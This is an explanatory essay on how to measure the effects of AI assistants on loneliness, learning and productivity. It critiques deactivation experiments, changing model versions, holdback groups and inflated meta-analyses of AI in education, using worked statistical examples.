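Ordinary users are easier to persuade to give up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a deactivation experiment, a design used earlier to study Facebook. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes such as work or looking things up. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

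Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported seeing others in person more often (0.18 SD) and having more social support (0.10 SD). Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

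The reported p-value for the main result, 0.028, implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Measuring the same people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than planned, but an effect still had to measure about 0.09 SD to be significant. As with the school trials that were barely significant, the estimate is more likely to be too large than too small. The later estimate of 0.16 SD is even less precise and doesn't show that the effect grew.

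Unequal payments also make the groups harder to compare. People in the two-week group received an $80 bonus if they complied, and people in the one-day group received $5.71. This may be why 86% of the first group completed the final survey but only 74% of the second. An analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but it could only adjust for differences that the researchers measured. The bonus could also have affected how people felt about the experiment, and perhaps about the two weeks themselves.

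The participants had all said beforehand that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so, as in METR's experiment, the people who would miss AI most were the least likely to take part. Giving it up might have changed those people's social lives more, or just made them miserable.

### Everyone knows which group they are in

In a drug trial, the comparison group can take a dummy pill, so patients don't know whether they are getting the drug. But people who give up ChatGPT for two weeks know they have given it up. Those who expect a break from screens to do them good may feel better because of that expectation, or may say they feel better because they think the researchers want to hear it. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed call these expectancy effects. Researchers can avoid telling graders which essays involved AI, but participants who rate their own loneliness still know whether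 they used it.

Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group one day without AI partly to make the two groups' experiences more alike. Several results also suggest that people weren't just trying to please the researchers. If they had been, they might have reported better moods and higher well-being too, and they didn't. The gap between the groups in how many people they saw each day also widened over the two weeks, as one would expect if people were gradually changing their routines. Still, repeatedly asking people about their social life may make them more sociable, especially if they have just been told to give something up.

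The researchers could compare people's reports with a record of their behavior on one outcome, time spent on AI. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (0.43 SD less). Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data, the recorded difference was in the same direction but not significant. The records varied too much to prove the self-reports wrong, but the strongest evidence of a lasting change in habits comes from people's own accounts.

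Whether researchers should remove the effects of expectations depends on whether they want to study the software or the decision to introduce it. A school that introduces an AI tutor will tell pupils they have one, and if this makes them work harder, the extra work is part of the effect of introducing it. But the extra work isn't evidence that the tutor explains fractions well, and it may not last once AI tutors are ordinary.

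### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

People who give up an assistant after two years don't return to the life they would have had if they had never used it. They may be out of practice at writing or out of the habit of asking colleagues for help. Let N be a person's outcome if they never start using an assistant, U their outcome if they keep using it, and S their outcome two weeks after stopping. Trials that introduce a tool to new users estimate U − N, and deactivation experiments estimate U − S.

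| | Minutes to write a report | Loneliness score |
|---|---|---|
| Never started (N) | 60 | 2.0 |
| Still using it (U) | 40 | 2.4 |
| Stopped two weeks ago (S) | 75 | 2.3 |
| Effect of having started (U − N) | −20 | +0.4 |
| Effect of not stopping (U − S) | −35 | +0.1 |

This person now takes longer to write a report without the assistant than they would if they had never had one, so the deactivation experiment overstates the time saved. It understates the harm to their social life, because two weeks is too short to rebuild lapsed friendships. Both results are still useful to someone deciding whether to quit, but a school deciding whether to introduce an assistant needs to know the effect of starting to use one.

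Zhao and colleagues found a larger fall in loneliness among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, while daily time spent on it made no detectable difference. This would make sense if the assistant gradually became part of people's routines. But people were not randomly assigned a date to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters differ from later ones in many ways. Zhao and colleagues point out that trials of first-time use will become harder to run as non-users disappear, so more of the evidence is likely to come from people who stop using assistants.

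### Compared with a diary, a stranger or another chatbot

The finding can also depend on what the comparison group does instead. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to behave like a caring friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

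Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, eased loneliness no more than writing in a diary, although students reported less negative mood after chatting. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it, and the students were more likely to return support to a person than to Sam.

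Suppose students' loneliness scores fell by 2 points after using a chatbot, 2 after keeping a diary, 5 after texting a stranger, and not at all after doing nothing. The chatbot would help compared with doing nothing, make no difference compared with a diary, and be worse than texting a stranger. A journalist could report any of these results as the effect of the chatbot. The diary is a demanding comparison because it also gives students a small daily task and a reason to reflect on their day, which may account for some of what people gain from a chatbot.

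With about 99 students per group, the trial had 80% power to detect differences of about 0.40 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for students' initial loneliness. So the chatbot may have been slightly better or worse than the diary. The most relevant comparison also depends on the person. A first-year student lives among hundreds of potential friends, but a housebound 85-year-old's realistic alternative to a chatbot may be television. The study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, makes a similar point about isolated older adults.

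In a four-week trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues compared chatbot users only with other chatbot users. They randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of format (text or one of two voices) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended), and asked all of them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, because no group went without a chatbot, the fall could have been due to holidays or the time of year.

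The finding that attracted more attention was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it rather than being randomly assigned a time. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range of 1 to 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which removes some of the selection bias. The adjustment can't remove the effect of later events, such as a flatmate moving out, that could make someone both chat for longer and feel lonelier.

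Adjusting for time spent can bias even a randomized comparison. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people with a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely than people with a text chatbot who used it for the same amount of time. But voice also made people talk for longer. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who spends 6 minutes a day is therefore typical of the voice group but would be an unusually heavy user in the text group. If lonelier people tend to chat for longer, the voice group will look better in this comparison even if voice has no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid the problem.

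To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use AI, for example by limiting some to 5 minutes a day and asking others to use it for 30. That would be easier than keeping anyone off AI completely, but people told to chat for half an hour may not be much like people who want to.

### Persuading people instead of forbidding them

Most trials can't block 36 websites, and even a block on a laptop may not stop people from using their phones. To limit this contamination, the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest lending people restricted laptops, scheduling the two groups at different times, or offering an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to having used AI without losing their payment. Rewarding people for good results may make contamination worse, because it gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

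Some of the interviewees also suggest excluding people who broke the rules, but this can bring back selection bias, for example if the weakest students in the comparison group are the ones who use a chatbot. It is safer to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, record who used AI, and account for that use in the analysis.

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose some people to receive a nudge, such as a free subscription or a short training session, and leave the others to do as they like. They expect many people in both groups to use AI. Suppose 40% of people would use an assistant without the nudge, 60% would use one with it, and the average outcome ends up 0.04 SD higher in the nudged group.

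| Kind of person | Share | Uses it without the nudge | Uses it with the nudge | Effect of the nudge on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it anyway | 40% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Persuaded by the nudge | 20% | No | Yes | 0.20 SD |
| Won't use it either way | 40% | No | No | 0 |

Only the persuaded 20% behave differently because of the nudge, so the whole difference of 0.04 SD must come from them:

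effect on the people persuaded = 0.04 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20 SD

This is the same division that gave the effect on users when a school offered an assistant to 100 students, except that some of the comparison group now use it too. The encouragement design needs a much larger sample. An ideal trial, in which nobody in the comparison group used AI and everyone else did, would need about 390 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20 SD. With a nudge that raises use by only 20 percentage points, the effect to detect is 0.04 SD, which takes about 9,800 people per group, or 25 times as many. The required sample is proportional to 1/(difference in use)², so a nudge that raised use by 40 percentage points would need only about six times as many people as the ideal trial.

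Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies any error in the difference between the groups by five. If the training session includes general study tips that raise the trained group's results by 0.01 SD, the difference becomes 0.05 SD, and the estimated effect is 0.25 SD instead of 0.20. The calculation also fails if the nudge puts some people off using the assistant or makes existing users rely on it more.

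Even if all the assumptions hold, the 0.20 SD applies only to people who wouldn't have used the assistant without a nudge. It doesn't measure the effect on the 40% who use it anyway, who may be the heaviest users and the ones people worry about most. This limitation hardly matters to a ministry considering free subscriptions, which would mainly want to know about the people it could persuade.

### Holdback groups, staged rollouts and outages

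An AI company can create a comparison group without recruiting anyone. When it launches a new feature or model, it can keep a random group of users, called a holdback group, on the old version for several months. If a company with a billion users held back 1% of them, the group would contain 10 million people. Surveying 10,000 people from the holdback group and 10,000 who have the new version would be enough to detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations on loneliness, provided that the people who answered were similar in both groups.

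Users may not notice which version they have, so expectations distort the results less than in a deactivation experiment. But the experiment again compares one version of AI with another. If each of ten updates made people lonelier by 0.01 SD, the total harm would be 0.10 SD, but the difference between each holdback group and the updated users would be too small for the survey to detect. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues compared such gradual shifts in the baseline to the story of the boiling frog. A company could measure the total by keeping one group on the original version throughout, but after a year or two those users might well have left for a competitor.

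A staged rollout gives everyone the product eventually, but at different times. Another interviewee called this an underused opportunity, since companies often can't launch to everyone at once. If the order is random, the people still waiting are a fair comparison group until they get the product. But if a company starts with its keenest customers or the countries with the lightest regulation, the early and late groups may differ before either gets the product.

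Researchers can partly allow for such differences by comparing *changes* instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts an AI coding tool and its weekly code changes rise from 100 to 130, while a firm that hasn't adopted it yet goes from 80 to 95 over the same months. The estimated effect is

(130 − 100) − (95 − 80) = 15 changes a week

This assumes that the first firm would also have gained 15 without AI. If it adopted the tool because it was expanding quickly and would have gained 25 anyway, the true effect is only 5. Researchers can check whether the two firms were growing at the same rate before adoption. If they were, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still have changed at the first firm when it adopted AI.

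*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used this method on 718 firms that adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise as much, because people had to spend longer reviewing code when agents were used. A trial of individual programmers could easily miss this, since the delay falls on the colleagues who review their work. Because the firms chose when to adopt the tools, the estimates are less reliable than those from a random rollout would be.

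Both kinds of study have produced inconsistent results for programmers so far. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the results of randomized field experiments range from no significant change in the amount of code that projects accept to a significant increase. Results from studies that infer AI use from traces in the code range from no effect to a 40% increase. Some of the increases faded after a few months.

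Sometimes a comparison group appears by accident, when a service breaks down or a government blocks it. *AIDev* (2026) cites a study which estimated that programmers' productivity fell by 6.4% during a temporary regional restriction on language models. Nobody had to volunteer, so the estimate can include people who would have refused to join METR's experiment however much it paid. But some programmers probably bypassed the restriction, which would make the estimated fall too small, and others may have postponed work until it ended, which would make it too large. Like a deactivation experiment, a block also measures how people cope without a tool they had planned to use, and a few days or weeks gives them little time to relearn how to work without it.

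## What does a study show when the model has changed since?

Even a trial with a fair comparison group can describe a product that no longer exists. In the notation used earlier, Yᵢ(1) is a person's outcome with the assistant, and it has a definite value only if the assistant stays the same throughout the trial. A drug company can ensure this by using the same recipe for every capsule, but an AI company may change the underlying model, its hidden instructions, the filters that block some requests, or features such as web search, often without telling anyone.

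The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed often couldn't see which version of a model their participants were using. The cybersecurity researcher whose model began refusing more requests couldn't get the earlier version back, and warned that in a longer study a team could miss such a change and end up comparing results from two different tools.

The model is more likely to change during a longer study. If a company makes a significant change every two months on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change is about 11% during a one-week study and about 75% during a 12-week study.

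How much a model change undermines a study depends on who gets the new version. Suppose everyone in a 12-week trial gets an update after week 6, and pupils with the tutor gain 0.02 SD a week before it and 0.01 SD a week after it. The trial will correctly measure a gain of 0.18 SD, but that gain comes from six weeks with each version, a combination nobody will get again. A school that buys the tutor afterwards will use the newer version for all 12 weeks and should expect a gain of 0.12 SD.

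An update that reaches only some participants can bias the comparison. Suppose a trial randomly assigns pupils to a tutor that offers hints or one that gives answers, and the two work equally well. If the company moves only the hint tutor to a better model that adds 0.05 SD, the gain will look like an effect of the hints. A partial update does less harm when the comparison group has no assistant, because the trial still measures the average effect of a mixture of versions. But researchers can't fairly compare people who got the update with people who didn't, because the company may have given it to paying customers or certain countries first.

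### The users and the alternatives change too

People also get better at using AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from an assistant, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with AI now with how well they would do with the same model after a few years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on how well people would do after practice, which a trial of beginners doesn't measure.

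In an Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 after further adjustments for factors such as country and choice of model. The gap may reflect learning, but people who got poor results may have left before six months, and early adopters may have been more skilled from the start.

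Users' opinions of an assistant can change within a single study. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group rated a chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, over successive sessions. If people check a chatbot's answers less as they come to trust it, its effect on them could change even if the software doesn't. Users may also get better at using a chatbot, but this isn't always good for learning, since a student may get better at having it produce finished homework.

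The alternatives to the assistant also improve. The invented exam averages below are for pupils in a trial and for similar pupils a year later.

| | During the trial | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 60 | 65 |
| Without it | 55 | 62 |
| Effect | +5 | +3 |

A better model added 3 points to the scores of pupils with the assistant, and the pupils' greater skill added 2. But pupils without the assistant gained 7 points, because their search engine and revision software had also improved. The assistant's effect therefore shrank from +5 to +3, although the assistant got better. Someone who saw only those two effects might conclude that the new model was worse.

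### Staged research or quick trials

Researchers disagree about how to study tools that keep changing. In the Brookings Institution commentary *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue that randomised trials suit stable products and that most early-stage AI tools aren't stable. A state deciding what to buy can't wait years for a study of a version that no longer exists. They recommend starting with "implementation R&D", in which researchers watch how teachers use a tool, refine it, and check whether it changes the behaviour it is meant to. Large trials would come later, once the tool is stable.

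This order is sensible, and it resembles Sims and colleagues' advice to test one step of a programme before paying for a large trial. But observing teachers and collecting usage data can't by themselves show an effect, and Alicea and McCormick write that their approach is no substitute for randomised trials. They also recommend A/B tests, such as comparing two versions of an AI tool for coaching teachers. These are smaller, quicker randomised trials, but they can't show whether either version is better than no tool. The bigger difficulty is that an AI tool may never become stable enough for the large trial to begin.

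*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomising from the start, in short trials that teachers run themselves and repeat as the product changes. Its example is Medly, an AI tutor for science pupils in England. Over four weeks, a random half of the pupils did one Medly activity of about 30 minutes each week, while the rest spent the same time revising the topic however they liked. The Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher on a test written for the trial (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

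Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last, and dropout was higher in the comparison group (33.2% against 27.7%). If the comparison group's extra dropouts were all among the strongest pupils, and the two groups otherwise lost the same kinds of pupils, dropout would account for about 0.15 SD of the gain. If the extra dropouts were all among the weakest, the true gain would be about 0.15 SD larger. Medly also paid for the evaluation and provided access to schools already using its product. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional.

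Usage data would have provided weaker evidence even sooner. Each extra question pupils answered on Medly was associated with 0.18 more marks on the test, but keen pupils probably answered more questions and would have done well anyway.

Quick trials are better evidence than usage data, but they are too imprecise to track most changes between versions. The interval in the Medly trial implies a standard error of about 0.077 SD. The difference between two such trials has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.108, so they would have 80% power to detect a change in the effect only if it was at least 2.80 × 0.108 = 0.30 SD. A new version could therefore lose most of Medly's estimated benefit, and a repeat trial might well miss the loss. Pooling several trials narrows the interval, but the pooled figure describes the next version only if the effect varies little between versions. A four-week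 trial also can't detect a harm that takes a year to build up, however often researchers repeat it.

### Keeping the old model available

Researchers can avoid model changes during a trial if the developer freezes one version for them. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee this for the length of a study, label each version of the model and its settings, and give researchers controlled access to older ones. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), an evaluation of software that matches patients to medical trials, shows the level of detail required by recording the settings and the versions of the code, prompts and model. It limits its results to those configurations and recommends treating any substantial change as a new version, which hospitals should test before using it on patients.

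Freezing a model makes it clear what the trial tested, but applying the result to a newer version means assuming that the two have about the same effect. Freezing the model also stops developers from fixing faults they discover during the trial. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) raised this objection about health apps.

An old version could be more useful in a later trial. If researchers randomly gave next year's pupils either the old tutor or the new one, any difference would come from the software, because both groups would have the same experience with AI and the same alternatives. Adding a third group with no tutor would let them measure how much the old version's effect had changed since the first trial.

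Researchers can sometimes reuse part of an old result directly. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, studied models that flag high-risk patients for extra tests or treatment. If the old and new models both flag a patient, doctors should do the same thing, so that patient's result in the old trial also counts as evidence about the new model. In simulated breast-screening trials, reusing results this way cut the number of new patients needed by 46.6%.

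The saving depends on how often the models agree. The older model had flagged between 2.5% and 64.8% of the patients that a newer model placed in the top 5% for risk, depending on the comparison. The method also assumes that the patients, the treatment and the way doctors respond to a flag haven't changed. It would be hard to use for chat assistants, because two models rarely give the same answer and each reply affects what the user types next.

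### Trials that versions can join and leave

Medicine also uses platform trials, which test many treatments under one set of rules, so researchers can add new treatments and drop failing ones without starting again (Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira, 2026, *Adaptive platform trials*). Within months of the COVID-19 outbreak, one such trial showed that dexamethasone helped hospital patients with the disease. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding each new version of a medical AI model to the trial as a new treatment. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* proposes something similar for education, a permanent network of volunteer school districts that would run quick randomised trials of new tools every term.

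Part of a platform trial's efficiency comes from sharing a comparison group. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes 1,570 people with the tool and 1,570 without it. Four separate trials would need 12,560 people, while testing four versions at once against one comparison group would need 7,850. But new AI models tend to replace old ones. If the four versions arrive in four successive terms, each needs its own comparison group, and the total is 12,560 again.

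Researchers could reuse the comparison groups from earlier terms, but only if they assume that life without the tool hasn't changed since. Ferreyro and colleagues advise against this even for ordinary treatments, because patients who join later may differ from those who joined earlier. With AI, the alternatives improve too, so the assumption is even less safe.

A standing network would still save time on recruiting schools and agreeing on tests, which may be the greater benefit. But it needs a steady supply of new versions to justify its cost. *Characteristics, Progression, and Output of Randomized Platform Trials*, a review of medical platform trials, found that only 58.3% had ever added a treatment. The rest may have paid the higher set-up costs without benefiting from them.

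Schools can reuse the network and its tests when the model changes, so they only have to assume that a result holds until the next round of testing, perhaps a term later. The same Brookings commentary also sets out a slower path, in which a tool goes from a pilot to 5% of students and then to a whole district over about 30 months. By the last stage, the tool may well run on a different model from the one that passed the pilot.

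Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose letting a medical language model keep learning during the trial while researchers monitor it. Such a trial would measure the combined effect of the model and the way its developer updates it. The result would apply to later versions only if the developer kept updating the model in much the same way.

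### Testing the idea instead of the product

Mohr and colleagues proposed that trials of health apps test a principle, such as whether setting goals and getting feedback makes people exercise more. Before the trial, researchers would write down which parts of the app embody the principle and can't change. Developers could improve everything else as long as they reported the changes. For example, they might replace a typed exercise diary with automatic tracking. Mohr and colleagues warn that even this could matter, because writing the diary may itself make people notice how little they exercise.

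One principle for AI tutors might be that hints teach more than answers, which Bastani and colleagues tested in Turkey. Harrison and colleagues expect such teaching functions to change less than the models and screens that deliver them. That is plausible, but a finding about a feature carries over to a new model only if the feature makes the same difference there. The Turkish hint tutor, for example, also had the correct solutions. If a newer chatbot rarely gets the problems wrong, any advantage from having the solutions will mostly disappear, but an advantage from withholding answers may remain.

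Researchers could check whether the feature's effect has changed by running the same test on two models, but this would be expensive. Detecting a change of 0.10 SD in the effect takes about 6,300 people per group, by the arithmetic for subgroups given earlier.

### Forecasting the result

Language models may be able to predict what a trial would find. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans of studies, nearly all randomised, whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and a mean error of 0.098. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 and a mean error of 0.122.

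Some of that error is chance in the trials rather than a fault in the forecasts. After removing it, where the data allowed, Vivalt found a mean squared error of 0.0145, which corresponds to a typical error of √0.0145 = 0.12 SD. By the standard-error formula given earlier, the forecasts were about as accurate as a trial with

n = 2 / 0.0145 ≈ 140 people per group

This is impressive, since the studies of AI in mathematics learning described earlier averaged only about 82 participants per group. But an error of 0.12 SD is twice the average effect in the 141 large school trials, so a forecast can't reliably distinguish a typical school programme from one that has no effect. A few papers that the models forecast badly account for much of the error, so most forecasts are more accurate than this.

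The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

The 36 papers in the full sample include trials of AI tutoring, AI help with drafting patents, and conversations with AI as a remedy for loneliness. The accuracy figures pool these with studies of other subjects, such as electricity use and savings in Kenya, so forecasts about AI assistants may be more or less accurate than average. Vivalt also selected studies with detailed plans, and those with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast.

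A forecast about a new assistant assumes that people will respond to it much as they responded to whatever was described in the forecasting model's training data. That is reasonable for a slightly better tutor, but less so for the first assistant that can do a student's entire coursework. A forecast also predicts the result a trial will report, including any exaggeration caused by participants dropping out or by a test that matches the lesson too closely. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where the forecasts are least certain and the answer could change a decision. This could help researchers choose which new versions of an AI assistant to test, but they would need to keep testing some of the others to check whether the forecasts were still accurate.

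## How far can the published studies be trusted?

Most papers about AI in schools weren't designed to measure its effects on pupils and can't establish them. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 818 papers held in October 2025 in a Stanford University repository of research relevant to American schools (K-12 education). About 46% were descriptive and 46% were technical, such as tests of whether a language model can mark short answers. Only 8% were randomised trials, and 5% were quasi-experiments, which compare groups that weren't randomly assigned.

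Only 20 papers offered strong evidence of cause and effect, and 14 of those were about students. None tested a student tool in American schools, although 54% of American middle and high school students used AI for schoolwork in 2025, according to a survey cited by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the count in November 2026. The repository had doubled to 1,686 papers by the end of June, and the number of strong studies had risen from 20 to 52. Of the 868 new papers, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model screened the papers and passed 97 on to human reviewers, who accepted 32 as strong. The model may have rejected some good studies, and the repository draws mainly on one preprint site, so 52 is probably an undercount.

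"Strong" describes a study's design, not its length or relevance. Some of the original 20 studies consisted of a single session of about 20 minutes. The findings are also still changing. In March, the Stanford group reported that tools built to guide students' reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots. By November, with 28 more student studies, it reported that educational tools don't always do better and that nobody yet knows which features matter most.

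In *An Audit Finds Serious Flaws in Research on AI in Education*, the education writer Downes (2026) is wary of such counts because anyone can collect 900 studies and declare 20 of them good enough. Downes thinks the criticism of the research is probably sound but that "quality" in education is an open question. But the Stanford reviewers ask a narrower question, whether a study's design can show cause and effect, and they base their criteria on a published American government handbook. Someone who disagrees with them about what schools are for could still check their decisions.

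### How weak studies add up to a confident average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the precise ones. If study *i* finds an effect *dᵢ* with standard error *SEᵢ*, the simplest version is

pooled effect = Σ(dᵢ / SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Averaging *k* equally precise studies reduces chance error, cutting the standard error from SE for a single study to SE/√k, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the studies share.

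Suppose 100 studies each give 50 students extra weekly sessions with a chatbot and compare them with 50 students who get no sessions. The extra study time raises scores by 0.50 SD, and the chatbot itself adds nothing. Each study has a standard error of 0.20 SD, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89. Pooling the studies narrows the interval to between 0.46 and 0.54, which a reader would take as overwhelming evidence that the chatbot raised scores.

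Averages from real studies can also look more reliable than they are. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, Yeo and Lansford (2025) combined 228 studies and reported a correlation of 0.53 between AI and cognitive outcomes, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.61. Under the usual conversion, which assumes two equal groups, that correlation equals an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations, some 20 times the average in the 141 large school trials. An effect of that size would move an average student ahead of nearly 90% of the comparison group, which is hard to believe as an average across all the uses of AI in these studies.

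### What the critics found

Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 reported substantial benefits, according to *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026). The 14 he audited had more than 3,000 citations in total and were gaining about 200 a month. He found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist, and conclusions that went well beyond the data. Some of the underlying studies cited work on generative AI supposedly published before the technology was publicly available.

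Many of the underlying studies did not measure how much AI improved learning. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured how anxious students felt after talking to a chatbot.

O'Neill concluded that none of the 14 meta-analyses had a valid basis for its claims. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a commentary by Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh, quotes the reasons. None had a coherent definition of what it was measuring or checked adequately for publication bias, and all of them combined studies whose results differed severely. The statistician Elizabeth Tipton compares pooling every use of AI to asking whether mathematics education works, when the answer depends on how it is taught.

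Thirty-nine favourable reviews are also much weaker evidence than 39 favourable experiments, because reviews of the same subject tend to reuse the same studies. O'Neill adds that two-thirds of the journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited work on its benefits. Those calls may have discouraged researchers from submitting disappointing results, though they don't prove that editors turned any down.

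A prominent meta-analysis of 51 studies reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' performance. Springer Nature retracted it on 22 April 2026, nearly a year after publishing it, because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. By then other researchers had cited it more than 500 times, as Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports.

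Alyssa Lawson and colleagues had already examined the studies behind that meta-analysis and another one on ChatGPT, and found that most did not give the two groups comparable teaching. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues make a similar criticism of the second meta-analysis in *ChatGPT in Education*. If a class gets ChatGPT and a new way of teaching at the same time, researchers can't tell which one helped.

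The largest reanalysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* by František Bartoš and colleagues, covers 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. It combines several statistical models to adjust for favourable results being published more easily. This adjustment cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.20 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32. That would still be about three times the average in the large school trials. But the adjustment doesn't correct for unfair comparisons within the published studies, so the true average may well be lower.

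The prediction interval, the range for the effect in a new setting, ran from −1.52 to 1.91 SD. Few tools could do as much damage as −1.52 SD, which would move an average student into the bottom 7%, so much of the spread probably comes from mismatched comparisons, different tests and mistakes. Assuming a bell curve, the interval implies that AI would be harmful in about 41% of settings, but given those problems, that figure isn't a reliable forecast for schools.

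Several of the strong studies in the Stanford repository found that AI improved learning, several found no benefit over ordinary materials, and a few found harm. If the 39 meta-analyses summarised good evidence, we would expect at least some of them to have similarly mixed results.

### Whose test, and with AI or without?

Even a study with a fair comparison can measure the wrong outcome. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examines the outcomes used in studies from two recent meta-analyses, one on chatbots in general and one on ChatGPT. Only 12% of the studies used standardised achievement tests, and 10% used outcomes from students' real education, such as course grades. The critique's other concerns are tests written by the researchers, tests of very narrow content, and tests matched too closely to the lesson, all of which tend to produce larger effects.

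AI adds a new problem because some studies let students use it during the test. A meta-analysis that averages their results with scores from unaided exams treats two different outcomes as one measure of learning. In the Turkish trial, those outcomes moved in opposite directions.

The critique recommends analysing different types of outcome separately and giving priority to those furthest from the lesson. This would help, but real-life outcomes have their own weaknesses. In the Maryland trial, for instance, the participating instructors decided the grades.

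*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 188 effects from 133 studies by three purposes of education: gaining knowledge and skills, joining a community, and becoming an independent person.

| What the studies measured | Number of effects | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
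| Knowledge and skills, mostly academic performance | 123 | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.87 |
| Motivation, confidence and independence | 54 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| Communication and working with others | 11 | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.06 |

Only 6% of the effects concerned students' relations with other people, such as their willingness to speak or take part in group discussions. A parent can't learn from them whether a child who talks to a chatbot every evening will have fewer friends. None of the ten earlier meta-analyses that Huang and colleagues list covered social outcomes, although about half included motivation or confidence as well as performance.

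Huang and colleagues excluded studies whose groups differed in teaching method as well as in AI use, which should have removed some of the unfair comparisons. Their averages are still very large, and the narrow intervals conceal how much the studies disagree. For knowledge and skills, the standard error of the average is about 0.059 SD, which implies that individual results had a spread of roughly 0.059 × √123 = 0.66 SD. Huang and colleagues attribute 88% of the variance to real differences between studies rather than chance, so the spread of the underlying effects is about 0.66 × √0.88 = 0.62 SD. The prediction interval is then

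0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.62, or from about −0.46 to 1.96 SD

The results for a school adopting a chatbot could therefore range from a serious loss to a very large gain. Even this range may not apply to an American or European school, because 78% of the studies took place in Asia and 81% in higher education.

Four-fifths of the studies had 100 participants or fewer. For motivation, confidence and independence, the average effect was 1.04 SD in studies with up to 50 participants and 0.47 SD in those with more than 100. Huang and colleagues suggest that such benefits are easier to achieve in small programmes. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

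### Who runs the study

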